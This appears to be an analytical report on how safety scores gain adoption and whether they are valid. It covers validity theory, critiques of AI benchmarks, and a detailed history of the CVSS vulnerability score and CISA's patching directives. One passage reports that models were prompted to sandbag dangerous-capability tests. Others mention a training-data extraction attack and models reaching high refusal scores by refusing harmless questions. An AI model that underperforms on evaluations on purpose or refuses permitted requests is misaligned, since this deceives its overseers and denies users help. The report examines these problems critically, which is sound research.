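Research on a safety score also gives some support to the ordered scale. For *Digitizing Disclosure*, Dai and Luca (2020) worked with San Francisco and the review site Yelp on how the site displayed restaurant hygiene scores. They found that posting the scores was effective, and that a more prominent consumer alert added to the effect.

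The effect of comparison across suppliers is harder to isolate. In Pope's data, passing a rival in the same state was associated with 6.8% more patients, far more than the increase associated with rising one place in the national ranking. But passing a rival within a state usually requires rising several places nationally, and once Pope accounted for national rank, the extra effect was no longer statistically significant.

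None of these studies varied the cost of a score or the need for cooperation, so the case for both features rests on reasoning. An issuer that depends on volunteers will mostly score suppliers that expect to do well, and it will lack scores for many of the suppliers buyers most need to know about. Credit ratings show that a score can succeed without being cheap for the companies it covers, provided that a rule makes the rating worth the fee.

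The issuer of a score may look independent without being so. Qian notes that people regard third-party rankings as less biased than sellers' own claims, but buyers seldom check who pays the third party. Sellers can also choose which third party to quote. In *Strategic Disclosure*, Luca and Smith (2014) studied which rankings 240 business schools displayed on their websites. Schools that did poorly in *U.S. News* were more likely to show their certification from the Princeton Review, a competing guide. The Princeton Review doesn't publicly disclose how it turns survey answers into college ratings, according to *Study*, a research summary from the American Educational Research Association (AERA). A score can spread partly because suppliers who like their result advertise it for free.

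The direct evidence that readers respond to cut-offs comes from college rankings. Meyer and colleagues analysed 2,613 yearly observations of colleges from the rankings of 2004 to 2013 and found that applications dropped by 2% to 6% when a college slipped out of the top 50. The magazine's quality score showed no such drop at that point. In the printed college guide, the first page of the rankings always ended at or just before rank 50, and the effect was stronger in the earlier years, when more students used the printed guide. This shows that readers treat a threshold as meaningful even when it reflects little more than the length of a page. The BBB− requirements show that rule-writers like thresholds too, although we can't tell whether they would have used ratings without one.

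The claim that people adopt scores to defend their decisions is central to this view but has the weakest evidence. Credit union regulators warned in 2013 that many institutions had relied on ratings without doing their own analysis of investments. The institutions could have done this to protect themselves, or because they were short of staff. A proper test would give the same information to people who must justify their choices and people who don't have to, then compare how often each group follows the score. College applicants rarely have to justify their choices to a committee but still follow rankings, so self-defence can't be the only reason people use scores.

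Scores can keep their users under the same name even when their methods change. The magazine's college ranking began in 1983 as a poll of college presidents and by 2012 combined 15 indicators. Its hospital ranking began in 1990 as a survey of doctors and included hospital data from 1993. Readers kept using both, and Luca and Smith found that applicants responded when a revision of the formula moved a college up or down the ranking. Keeping the name helps a maker who wants to correct a bad method, as the makers of the software vulnerability score CVSS have tried to do. It also leads people to carry their trust in the old method over to a new and untested one.

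### Why ease of use can be a merit

Supporters of rough scores can accept most of this account and deny that it is a criticism, because a score protects people only if they can use it. For example, 1,000 buyers might each choose between a safe product and an unsafe one, with a 50% chance of picking the safe one by guessing. If 50 of them read a technical report that identifies the safe product 90% of the time, 20 more buyers choose it than would by guessing. If 600 look at a star rating that is right 70% of the time, 120 more do.

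Some of the features that make scores easy to use and defend also have other benefits. A fixed rule makes it harder for an official to favour a friend's company, and a written record gives the losing supplier something to appeal against. If an issuer can score firms without their permission, the worst firms can't opt out of the comparison. When buyers copy one another's choice of score, suppliers face one common test and can spend money on safety instead of on answering ten different questionnaires.

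A score may also influence the organizations it rates even if few buyers use it. According to a post on the Society of Hospital Medicine's blog, there is limited evidence that patients use rankings to choose a hospital, but disappointing results lead hospitals to examine themselves, move resources and sometimes improve. The author's hospital transformed its approach to quality and safety after a bad moment in 2003. The same post estimates that about 500 American hospitals can claim to be in the nation's top 100 because there are so many lists.

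The reply is convincing for an ordered scale, low cost and comparison across suppliers, which help people act on whatever information a score contains. It is much weaker for an issuer that merely looks independent, or for popularity and a familiar name, which make people trust a score without making it more informative. Wide use also increases the harm from a misleading score, just as it increases the benefit from an informative one. If the star rating in the example were right only 45% of the time, perhaps because suppliers had learned to game the test, its 600 users would buy 30 fewer safe products than if they had guessed.

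## The view that an unvalidated score misleads its users

Users can't tell from the label whether a star rating is right 45% of the time or 70% of the time. Critics therefore think that anyone who publishes a safety score, or writes one into a rule, should give its users evidence that it is accurate before they rely on it.

### From a score to a decision

Suppose a chatbot refuses 92 of 100 harmful requests in a test, and a hospital buys it for its patient website because the score is above 90. The score records only what happened in the test, so the hospital needs several assumptions to justify the purchase. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, recommends writing these assumptions down as an argument and checking each part, and says that more ambitious claims need more support. The table applies his four inferences to the hospital.

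| Inference | What the hospital assumes | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The tester counted the refusals correctly | A second tester who gets the same count |
| Generalisation | Similar requests would give a similar result | A large random sample of requests |
| Extrapolation | A model that refuses test requests also behaves safely with patients | Records of harm from hospitals that use it |
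| Decision | 90 is high enough for this use | An estimate of the harm the remaining failures would do |

Even the second inference is weak here. If the 100 requests are a random sample, the model's true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 96%, so the hospital can't be confident that it is above 90%. The purchase also depends on all four assumptions. If each is 90% likely to hold, independently of the others, the chance that all four hold is only about 66%.

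Critics say that most safety scores lack evidence to support extrapolating from test results to real-world safety. This is more plausible for AI than for cars, because governments have decades of road-death records against which car scores can be checked. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) write in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that valid and reliable evaluations do not yet exist for many aspects of real-world safety.

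### Two standards of validity

Even if the evidence existed, specialists would disagree about what it has to show. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, describes a century of disagreement among testing researchers, but also a consensus definition. The joint standards of three American professional associations define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use.

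Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject that approach for a simpler one. They hold that a test is valid for measuring a property if that property exists and differences in it cause differences in the score. A thermometer meets this standard because heat makes the liquid inside it expand. They don't think it's enough to show that a score correlates with other things, and they want researchers to study how the property produces the score.

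The consensus definition owes a lot to the psychologist Samuel Messick, who set out his view in a 1989 handbook chapter. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) restates the view that validity is a property of the meaning people give a score and the actions they take because of it. Messick also counted the consequences of using a score as evidence about its validity, but critics of safety scores sometimes miss that a bad consequence counts against a score only when a flaw in the score causes it. If a restaurant loses customers because its grade reflects a dirty kitchen, the loss is no evidence against the grade, but it would be if the inspector had lowered the grade for missing paperwork.

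A score can pass Kane's standard and fail Borsboom's. Chemists in the 18th century believed that burning materials released a substance called phlogiston, and they had ways of measuring it. *Truth and evidence in validity theory* (2013) points out that the evidence for those measurements was strong at the time, so Kane's approach would seem to make them valid, even though phlogiston doesn't exist. Kane has objected that talk of truth seems hollow in many testing situations, including most high-stakes ones. His objection is fair when applied to buyers, who can only go by the evidence they have.

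The opposite failure is probably more common with safety scores. NHTSA's frontal stars pass the causal test, because protection in a frontal crash exists and affects the dummies' readings. They still don't justify comparing a heavy SUV with a light sedan.

*Whose consensus is it anyway?*, a commentary on this debate, attributes much of the confusion to two uses of the word "valid". It can make a factual claim, that a test measures what it is meant to measure, or a judgement that an interpretation is justified, which may not involve measurement at all. An overall grade for an AI company combines results on quite different subjects, and there may be no single property, "company safety", that causes them all. If there isn't, the grade fails Borsboom's standard however carefully the experts did their work. Its makers can reply that they meant to summarise rather than to measure, but then they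 have to say which decisions the summary is useful for and show that it improves them.

Messick also thought that every test, to some degree, leaves out an important part of the property and picks up something irrelevant. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of criticism of AI tests, gives an example of the second problem. A model that looked for collapsed lungs in X-rays seemed highly accurate, but it had learned to spot the chest drain that doctors insert to treat the condition, so it was best at finding patients whom a doctor had already diagnosed. Its performance fell by over 20% without the images that contained drains.

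### What happens when people aim for the score

The argument so far has assumed that nobody tries to raise the score. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1979), the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more it invites corruption and distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples was President Nixon's crackdown on crime, which led police to record crimes as less serious than they were. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, had made a similar point about monetary policy in 1975, warning that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials use it for control. Eriksson and colleagues quote the popular version of Goodhart's law, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, that a measure is no longer a good measure once it becomes a target.

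Goodhart's and Campbell's laws both imply that teaching to the test makes a school's results less informative. Campbell's law also implies that pupils may learn less.

Goodhart's law covers more than one mechanism, and one of them involves no change in anybody's behaviour. Suppose products have a true safety averaging 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, and the test adds random error with the same standard deviation. Half the variance in scores is then noise. If true safety and error are both normally distributed, a product that scores 80 has an expected true safety of only 65, because products with very high scores usually had lucky errors as well as above-average safety. It is still the best choice if its rivals scored lower, but a buyer who takes the 80 at face value overestimates its safety by 15 points on average.

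A score can also fail because products move outside the range in which it worked. Among chatbots that refuse between 40% and 80% of harmful requests, more refusals may well go with less harm. But a developer may reach 99% by making the model refuse harmless questions too, such as a nurse's question about a dangerous dose. A test can also become outdated as the technology changes. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study which found that several prominent language benchmarks, including HellaSwag and WinoGrande, predate the use of models in chats, and that this has affected their validity in unforeseen ways.

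Deliberate manipulation is the most discussed way a score can mislead. In tests for dangerous capabilities, a developer that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to make its model score badly. Researchers showed in 2024 that they could prompt GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to underperform on dangerous tasks while maintaining their results on harmless ones.

An inflated score misleads buyers whether the developer manipulated it or inflated it by accident, and it can be hard to tell which happened. In 2023, two researchers found that GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from the coding site Codeforces that had appeared before 5 September 2021, but solved none of the later ones they tried. The model had probably memorised the older answers, which could have happened without its developer intending it.

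Retesting the top-scoring products helps correct for luck, and keeping the test questions secret or changing them makes manipulation harder. Neither measure helps with products outside the range of the existing data. Those products require new data on harm.

### The harm that critics expect

Critics mainly worry that a score will replace closer inspection. If 20 of 100 products are unsafe, and a buyer who inspects a product closely recognises an unsafe one nine times out of ten, inspecting all 100 would catch 18. Suppose a public score fails 12 of the unsafe products and passes the other eight. A buyer who saves time by inspecting only the products that failed would catch about 11. The buyer ends up worse off even though the score contains real information, because it replaced a more reliable check. Credit unions that relied on ratings alone ran the same risk.

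Suppliers can respond similarly, by shifting effort from what the score omits to what it covers. Some evidence for this comes from AI research, although it concerns tests of ability more than tests of safety. Eriksson and colleagues report that a comparison of medical AI benchmarks with clinicians' stated needs found no benchmarks for the tasks clinicians most urgently wanted help with. Other researchers argue that leaderboards that ignored bias and energy use let biased and wasteful models reach the top.

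Averages can also hide rare, severe failures. If one chatbot makes ten rude remarks in 1,000 tests and another gives out five working recipes for poison, the second gets the higher score, 99.5% to 99%. Weighting failures by severity would help, but not with failures too rare to turn up in the test. A model that passes all 1,000 tests could still plausibly fail up to 0.3% of the time, which would mean 300 failures a day if it received 100,000 such requests daily. Testers can also only include attacks they have thought of. In 2023, researchers got ChatGPT to output several megabytes of its training data by telling it to repeat the word "poem" forever.

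### The critics of AI benchmarks

The argument reached AI largely through two papers from 2021. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought psychologists' ideas about validity to computer science. They argued that many harms blamed on unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between a property and the data used to measure it. In one of their examples, a health-care algorithm used the cost of patients' care to estimate how much care they needed. It underestimated the needs of Black patients because hospitals had spent less on them.

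Deborah Raji and colleagues, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, criticized tests presented as measures of general ability. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. No museum can hold everything, and no fixed set of questions can cover "general" intelligence for the same reason. The objection also applies to a test of "safety" that doesn't specify which harms, to whom, or in what setting.

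Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024, more than half of them from 2023 or later. They sorted the criticisms of benchmarks into nine groups, including poor documentation, weak construct validity, commercial incentives, gaming, and benchmarks becoming standard because a popular model was tested on them. One of the reviewed studies examined 24 leading language-model benchmarks and found that only four came with the scripts needed to replicate the results. Another found that only nine of 30 models came with a report on how far their training data overlapped with the test questions.

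Eriksson and colleagues conclude that policymakers can't currently rely on benchmarks, alone or as the main method, for the safety assurances they want. They would rather have a standard way of judging which benchmarks to trust than have regulators agree on one standard benchmark.

This is good evidence that the faults exist, but not of how common they are. The reviewers started from the paper by Raji and colleagues, followed citations outwards, and kept only publications mainly about the shortcomings of benchmarks. The critics also overlap, since Raji and Wallach both co-wrote the 2025 call for an evaluation science. But employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic co-wrote it too, and they have little to gain from belittling the tests their employers advertise.

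That call by Weidinger and colleagues is the most constructive version of the critics' view. They want AI evaluators to learn from fields such as medicine and transport by tracking real-world performance, refining their measures over time, and building institutions to do the work. Their best example of tracking harm after release is a US database of suspected vaccine side effects. It helped reveal heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and adjusted dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. AI evaluation is far from this. Weidinger and colleagues cite a December 2023 count in which less than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with the system.

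### What the score replaces

Defenders of rough scores can use the critics' own history of measurement to support their case. Early thermometers disagreed with one another, and people discovered their faults by using them. If scientists had refused to take readings until they had a validated thermometer, they might never have got one. The analogy is limited, though, because scientists could check one thermometer against another by putting both in the same water. A safety score improves in this way only if somebody compares it with other tests or with records of harm.

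Defenders also question the evidence for the alternative, since a purchasing manager's impression has no error bars either and nobody publishes its failures. William Grove and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, combined 136 studies, mostly from medicine and psychology, and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that even formulas with equal weights often beat expert judgement, which weakens the objection that arbitrary weights make a score useless. But those researchers had records of what later happened to the patients or students, and the formulas used indicators that pointed in the right direction, neither of which is guaranteed for a new safety score.

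Whether a score leaves its users better or worse off depends on what they would do without it, as with the fleet manager and the first-time buyer. Showing that the score is inaccurate, or that people are inaccurate too, is therefore not enough to settle the dispute. In the example of the 100 products, a buyer who would never have inspected anything avoids 12 unsafe products by following the score and none without it.

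A direct test would randomly assign buyers to receive the score, the component results without a total, or neither, and then count the harm from what they bought. Buyers would have to remain free to do their own inspections, since the critics' main worry is that a score would lead them to stop. Detecting a fall in serious failures from 2% of purchases to 1% would take about 2,300 purchases in each group (for 80% power at the usual 5% significance level), and detecting a fall from 0.2% to 0.1% would take about 23,500. A trial of AI models would also have to finish before developers replaced the models. Messick accepted that researchers sometimes have to do without this kind of evidence, for instance when samples are too small, provided that the rest of the evidence is compelling.

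## Whether accuracy or rules carried adoption: the software vulnerability score CVSS

Software is one of the few fields where researchers can check a safety score against records of harm. Security firms log attacks, so anyone with access to the logs can compare the flaws that attackers used with the flaws that scored highest. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. It has done poorly in several such checks, but it was already part of the rules before those checks took place.

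### How CVSS got into the rules

Before CVSS, software makers rated flaws in their products on their own scales, so a company using products from several makers couldn't tell whether one maker's "critical" was worse than another's "high". The National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the US president, published a common scale in February 2005 and soon handed it to FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. Outside organisations had not reviewed that first version, and companies that tried it reported significant problems. FIRST issued version 2 in June 2007, 3.0 in 2015, 3.1 in 2019 and 4.0 in November 2023.

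Many organisations took up the score before anyone required it. The US standards agency NIST published free scores in its National Vulnerability Database, and in 2007 it explained version 2 to federal agencies in *The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and Its Applicability*. Large vendors also put the scores in their security notices. According to Cisco's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Q & A*, the "vendor or originator" computes the base score, so a company may be scoring flaws in its own products.

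The payment card industry made the CVSS score a pass-or-fail test. Merchants with internet-facing systems need regular external scans by an approved firm. By March 2010, the industry council's guide for those firms failed any scan that found a flaw scoring 4.0 or higher. The guide exempted flaws that can only take a system offline, whatever their score, because they don't expose card data. The council was evidently willing to overrule CVSS where it measured a harm irrelevant to card data, but otherwise it kept the cut-off.

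FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for US federal agencies, adopted CVSS next. By 2018 it had told providers to take a flaw's initial risk rating from its CVSS score in the national database. Providers then had 30 days to fix high-risk flaws and 90 days to fix moderate ones.

On 29 April 2019, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced BOD 19-02, a directive that civilian federal agencies had to follow (CISA, 2019). It gave them 15 days to fix critical flaws on systems reachable from the internet and 30 days to fix high-severity ones, as rated by CVSS. A 2015 directive had allowed 30 days for critical flaws, and CISA (2019) credits it with a substantial fall in the number left open longer than that. This is good evidence that deadlines speed up repairs, but it doesn't show that the agencies were repairing the right flaws.

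### How words become 9.8

To score a flaw under version 3.1, an analyst answers multiple-choice questions, and the formula replaces each answer with a decimal. The table shows the answers for a flaw that lets an attacker take full control of the data and the system over the network, without an account or any action by a user.

| Question | Answer | Value | Value of the mildest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
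| Where must the attacker be? | Anywhere on the network | 0.85 | 0.20 (physical access) |
| How complex is the attack? | Low | 0.77 | 0.44 (high) |
| What privileges does it need? | None | 0.85 | 0.27 (high) |
| Must a user do something? | No | 0.85 | 0.62 (yes) |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | 0.56 | 0 (none) |
| Loss of integrity | High | 0.56 | 0 (none) |
| Loss of availability | High | 0.56 | 0 (none) |

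The first four values give the exploitability of the flaw, and the other three give its impact:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] = 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.87

The sum is 9.76, which the formula rounds up to 9.8. Scores from 9.0 are critical, from 7.0 high and from 4.0 medium. (A flaw that lets the attacker reach beyond the vulnerable component has a slightly different formula, under which this one would score 10.)

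A single answer can change the deadline. If the attack works only when a user opens a file, 0.62 replaces the last 0.85 in the exploitability formula and the score falls to 8.8. The flaw is then rated high instead of critical, and under BOD 19-02 an agency had 30 days to fix it instead of 15.

The values also contain judgements that few users would notice. A "low" loss of confidentiality counts 0.22, and a "high" one counts about two and a half times as much. If the attacker in the example could read all the data but couldn't change or delete anything, the flaw would score 7.5 and could not be rated critical, however sensitive the data was. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from web servers, scored only 5.0 under version 2 and 7.5 under version 3, because the questions and the values had changed.

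*Understanding CVSS v3.1* describes how FIRST chose the formula's constants. FIRST's working group scored real vulnerabilities and sorted them into severity groups, then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until the results matched the groups. The formula therefore reproduces the opinions of a panel of specialists. It wasn't fitted to records of attacks or losses.

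One criticism, made on the website dotat.at, is that CVSS adds impact and exploitability, whereas risk managers normally multiply the size of a loss by its likelihood. If the attacker in the example needed physical access to the machine, exploitability would fall by 76%, but the score would fall only from 9.8 to 6.8. If the formula multiplied the two parts, the score would also fall by 76%, to about 2.3, well below the card industry's cut-off.

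### What the critics found

*Towards Improving CVSS* (2018), by Jonathan Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, is the best-known criticism of the formula. CVSS turns answers such as "low" and "high" into decimals and does arithmetic with them. Spring and colleagues saw no justification for this, because the answers have an order but no defined distance between them. They also objected that organisations used a severity score as though it measured risk. They proposed no longer converting the answers into numbers.

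Their paper makes an argument but reports no experiment, so it can't show that CVSS fails in practice. Formulas with arbitrary weights can still predict well, as Dawes found. Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci had already investigated whether CVSS does in *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (2014).

Allodi and Massacci borrowed a method that doctors used in the 1950s to link smoking to lung cancer. Researchers compare people who have a disease with similar people who don't, and check whether the suspected cause is more common in the first group. Allodi and Massacci's cases were roughly 1,300 flaws that the security firm Symantec had seen in real attacks. They matched these with flaws from public databases on characteristics such as how an attacker gains access. They then asked how much risk an organisation would remove by patching according to different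 signs of danger. They concluded that patching a flaw just because its score was high was equivalent to picking flaws at random. A published demonstration of an attack was a significantly better guide to what to patch, and the sale of an attack tool on the black market was the best.

CVSS does better in later figures. FIRST also publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. FIRST's guide to EPSS compares the two scores on about 139,000 flaws, about 3,900 of which attackers exploited in October 2023.

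| Rule | Share of all flaws to patch | Share of exploited flaws caught | Share of patched flaws that attackers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7.0 or more | 57% | 82% | 4% |
| EPSS of 10% or more | 2.7% | 63% | 65% |

CVSS did beat chance, since patching 57% of the flaws at random would have caught about 57% of the exploited ones. Compared with EPSS, it caught about 730 more exploited flaws but required about 76,000 more patches, or more than 100 for each extra exploited flaw. An organisation that could patch 57% of its flaws in time would be safer with the CVSS rule, but few can patch that many.

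The comparison is limited because FIRST was testing its own product and the data only cover attacks that its partners' sensors detected. It also doesn't refute Allodi and Massacci, who studied version 2 and matched the vulnerabilities they compared on characteristics that also go into the score. But "no better than chance" is too harsh a summary of the evidence as a whole.

Analysts also disagree about what score a flaw should get. Spring and colleagues cited an earlier survey in which more than half the respondents were not consistently within four points of the correct score. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Julia Wunder and colleagues (2024) surveyed 196 CVSS users online, who answered some of the scoring questions inconsistently even for very common types of flaw. In a follow-up survey, 59 of them scored the same flaws again, and 68% gave different severity ratings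 than before.

Unreliable scoring is a more basic problem than weak prediction because it affects CVSS whatever the score is meant to measure. The survey may overstate the problem if professionals take more care at work than in an unpaid questionnaire. Most respondents knew about the problems but still considered CVSS useful, so ignorance of its faults can't be the main reason people keep using it.

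### Severity, not risk

FIRST replies that CVSS measures severity and that users shouldn't treat it as a complete measure of risk. According to FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document*, the base score reflects characteristics of the flaw that stay constant over time and assumes a reasonable worst case. It doesn't reflect whether attackers are currently using the flaw. Answers to the specification's "temporal" questions about current threats and "environmental" questions about the user's own systems can adjust the base score.

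This is a fair reply to Allodi and Massacci, because a flaw can be severe even if no attacker has exploited it. Testing CVSS as a measure of severity would require checking whether high-scoring flaws do more damage once exploited, which neither the 2014 study nor the EPSS comparison did. But the reply doesn't address Wunder and colleagues' findings, and it doesn't justify a rule that sets deadlines by base score.

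To make the distinction harder to miss, version 4.0 labels scores to show whether they use only the base questions (CVSS-B) or also include information on threats and the user's environment (CVSS-BTE). It allows three answers instead of two to the question about user action, and asks separately about damage to the vulnerable system and to others connected to it. It replaces the arithmetic with a lookup table, as Radical Notion's explainer *How is a CVSS score calculated?* notes. FIRST sorted about 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 groups and had experts compare them. This answers part of the objection to the old formula, but the score still rests on expert opinion and is still a decimal.

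FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that when users leave the threat and environmental questions blank, CVSS uses the most severe answers. The flaw from the worked example therefore scores 9.3 by default under version 4.0. If the user adds that there are no known attacks and no published attack code, the score falls to 8.1, which is still rated "high".

### Three rivals

EPSS is the rival most similar to CVSS in form, since it also gives each flaw one number. In 2019, Spring and colleagues proposed replacing CVSS with a decision tree called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). The user answers a few questions, such as whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, and arrives at an action, such as "defer" or "immediate", instead of a number. The simplest rival is CISA's catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, a list of flaws that attackers have already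 used.

All three are free and cover flaws in many makers' products without needing the makers' consent. They differ from CVSS and from one another on several of the other adoption features.

| Adoption feature | CVSS | EPSS | SSVC | CISA's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordered scale | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100% | Ordered actions | Listed or not |
| A cut-off that fits a rule | 4.0, 7.0 or 9.0 | Any percentage, but scores change daily | The action itself | Being on the list |
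| An issuer that looks independent | Partly, since vendors may score their own flaws | Yes | Partly, since users answer some questions | Yes |
| A record that defends the decision | A stable public score | Only if the user saves that day's score | The answers given | A dated public entry |
| Use by others already | Very wide | Growing | Federal agencies | Federal agencies and many firms |
| A name that survives changes of method | Since 2005 | Through several models | Through several trees | The list itself, though its deadlines have changed |

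EPSS probably predicts attacks best, but its scores change daily, which makes it awkward to put in a contract. If a flaw has a 9% probability on Monday and 12% on Tuesday, an inspector who arrives months later needs to know which score applied on which day. The original SSVC let each organisation adapt its decision tree to its own needs, which makes sense for security but means that two organisations can reach different answers about the same flaw.

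CISA's list lacks an ordered scale, the feature best supported by evidence. But anyone can check whether a flaw is on the list, and a manager who patches everything on it can easily defend that choice.

### Why CISA moved away from the score

CISA created the list on 3 November 2021 in directive BOD 22-01. To be listed, a flaw needed an official identifier, reliable evidence of real attacks and a clear remedy. By default, agencies had two weeks to fix a listed flaw, or six months if its identifier dated from before 2021.

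CISA's case was largely about wasted effort. Its *BOD 22-01* says that attackers had publicly exploited less than 4% of all known flaws, and that some of the most damaging attacks combined several flaws rated only high, medium or low. Half of the exploited flaws were in use within two days of disclosure, so a 15-day deadline often came too late.

In July 2022, 56,342 flaws had critical or high scores and 787 were on CISA's new list, according to Bokan's presentation to NIST, *Binding Operational Directive 22-01*. Even if every listed flaw had scored 7.0 or more, an agency repairing high-scoring flaws would have reached a listed one only about once in every 72 repairs.

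The list may also well have left out thousands of flaws that attackers had used at some point. CISA counted more than 160,000 known flaws at the time and said attackers had used at most 4% of them, which would be 6,400. The list also can't warn anyone about a flaw before the first known victim. NIST has since proposed a measure called Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities, which estimates the chance that attackers have already used a given flaw.

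Score-based deadlines for US agencies continued after BOD 22-01, although that directive is sometimes described as ending them. In its own words, it "enhances but does not replace" BOD 19-02, and agencies had to follow both for more than four years. During that time, CISA's page about BOD 19-02 called the base score alone "insufficient to drive prioritization", but CISA still used it to set agencies' deadlines. If a flaw had no version 3 score, CISA used the version 2 score and counted a 10.0 as critical, because version 2 had no "critical" category. The same deadline could therefore depend on two different CVSS formulas.

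The score-based deadlines ended on 10 June 2026, when CISA issued BOD 26-04, which revokes both earlier directives (ExecutiveGov, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). Deadlines now depend on whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether the flaw is on CISA's list, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether it gives them partial or total control. *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, from CERT/CC, a group at the Software Engineering Institute, lists the deadline for each of the 16 combinations of answers.

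| Flaw and system | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not listed, not exposed | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not listed, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Listed, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and a forensic check |
| Listed, exposed | 14 days | 3 days and a forensic check | 3 days | 3 days and a forensic check |

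The 9.8 flaw from the worked example gives attackers total control, and they could probably automate the attack. On an exposed system, it must be fixed within three days, even if nobody has exploited it yet. On an internal system, where BOD 19-02 didn't apply, the limit is 60 days unless the flaw is added to the list. If attackers couldn't automate the attack, the fix on the internal system could wait until the next major upgrade, though the base score is the same in all these cases.

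At one large agency that CISA analysed, 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Jonathan Spring, who had led the 2018 critique, was by then a senior technical adviser at CISA and co-wrote the blog post explaining the new approach.

### How far the rivals have got

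Specialists mostly welcomed the change but doubted that agencies could carry it out. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list, wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" about a three-day deadline across more than a hundred agencies. The law firm Wiley Rein called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), and warned that people might mistake them for a standard that every organisation should meet.

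The data may also be incomplete. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) says the agency publishes answers to three of the four questions for every known flaw. VulnCheck's *CISA BOD 26-04* puts the coverage at 45.8%, which would leave agencies to judge automation and impact for the remaining flaws. VulnCheck sells this kind of data and so benefits from pointing out the gap, but if its figure is right, analysts could disagree when using the new system, as they do with CVSS.

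Another vendor, Tenable, found that attackers can't automate 61% of the flaws they exploit, and warned against fixing only the automatable ones. The directive largely avoids this mistake, because it requires a listed flaw to be fixed within 14 days even if attackers can't automate it, and within three days if the flaw also gives them total control of an exposed system.

Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to meet the new timelines. FedRAMP (2026) responded to the directive in June by bringing forward its new vulnerability rules for cloud providers from June 2027 to the same date, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. It called the monthly scanning that most of its older certified services relied on "insufficient". CISA was already setting very short deadlines in the autumn. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 27 October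 that an order left agencies two days to act, although the extent of successful attacks was still unclear.

Organisations outside government have paid more attention to the list than they have acted on it. CISA officials cited a Verizon report which found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. EPSS has influential supporters, but the directive's four questions do not include it. Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to "patch smarter"* (2026) quotes a specialist at Cisco's security research group who recommends using EPSS as an additional signal.

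CVSS remains in wide use. The directive doesn't bind the card industry, and most published scores still come from version 3 rather than version 4.0. The new federal rule may also partly depend on CVSS. Securin's *SSVC Just Got Teeth* points out that analysts can work out two of the four answers, on automation and technical impact, from the answers used to calculate a flaw's CVSS score. The CVSS questions may therefore stay in use even if the total score does not, which would suit the critics, who objected mainly to the arithmetic.

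### Which came first

Adoption came well before good evidence of accuracy. The card industry's cut-off was in force at least four years before Allodi and Massacci published their comparison, and CISA tied deadlines to the score in 2019, after both that study and the critique by Spring and colleagues. Rules can't explain the early uptake either, because vendors and NIST were using CVSS before anyone had to. They needed a common scale and CVSS was free, and later rules made it hard to abandon.

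Evidence did matter to CISA, but the agency was in an unusual position. It could collect reports of attacks and see how few high-scoring flaws attackers used. The agencies it was responsible for faced far more urgent repairs than they could carry out, so the score's false alarms took time away from more important repairs. CISA could also write the replacement into a binding rule, so no agency had to be the first to switch. The card industry's council can write binding rules too, but merchants pay for the unnecessary repairs, so the council has less reason to look for a better measure.

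CISA replaced one easily checked rule with another. An inspector can check whether a flaw is on the list as quickly as compare its score with a cut-off of 7.0, and the decision tree still produces a deadline in days. EPSS has better published evidence that it predicts exploitation than CVSS does, but it is harder to turn into a fixed obligation, and CISA left it out.

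## Whether safety scores predict accidents: car crash stars and contractor injury rates

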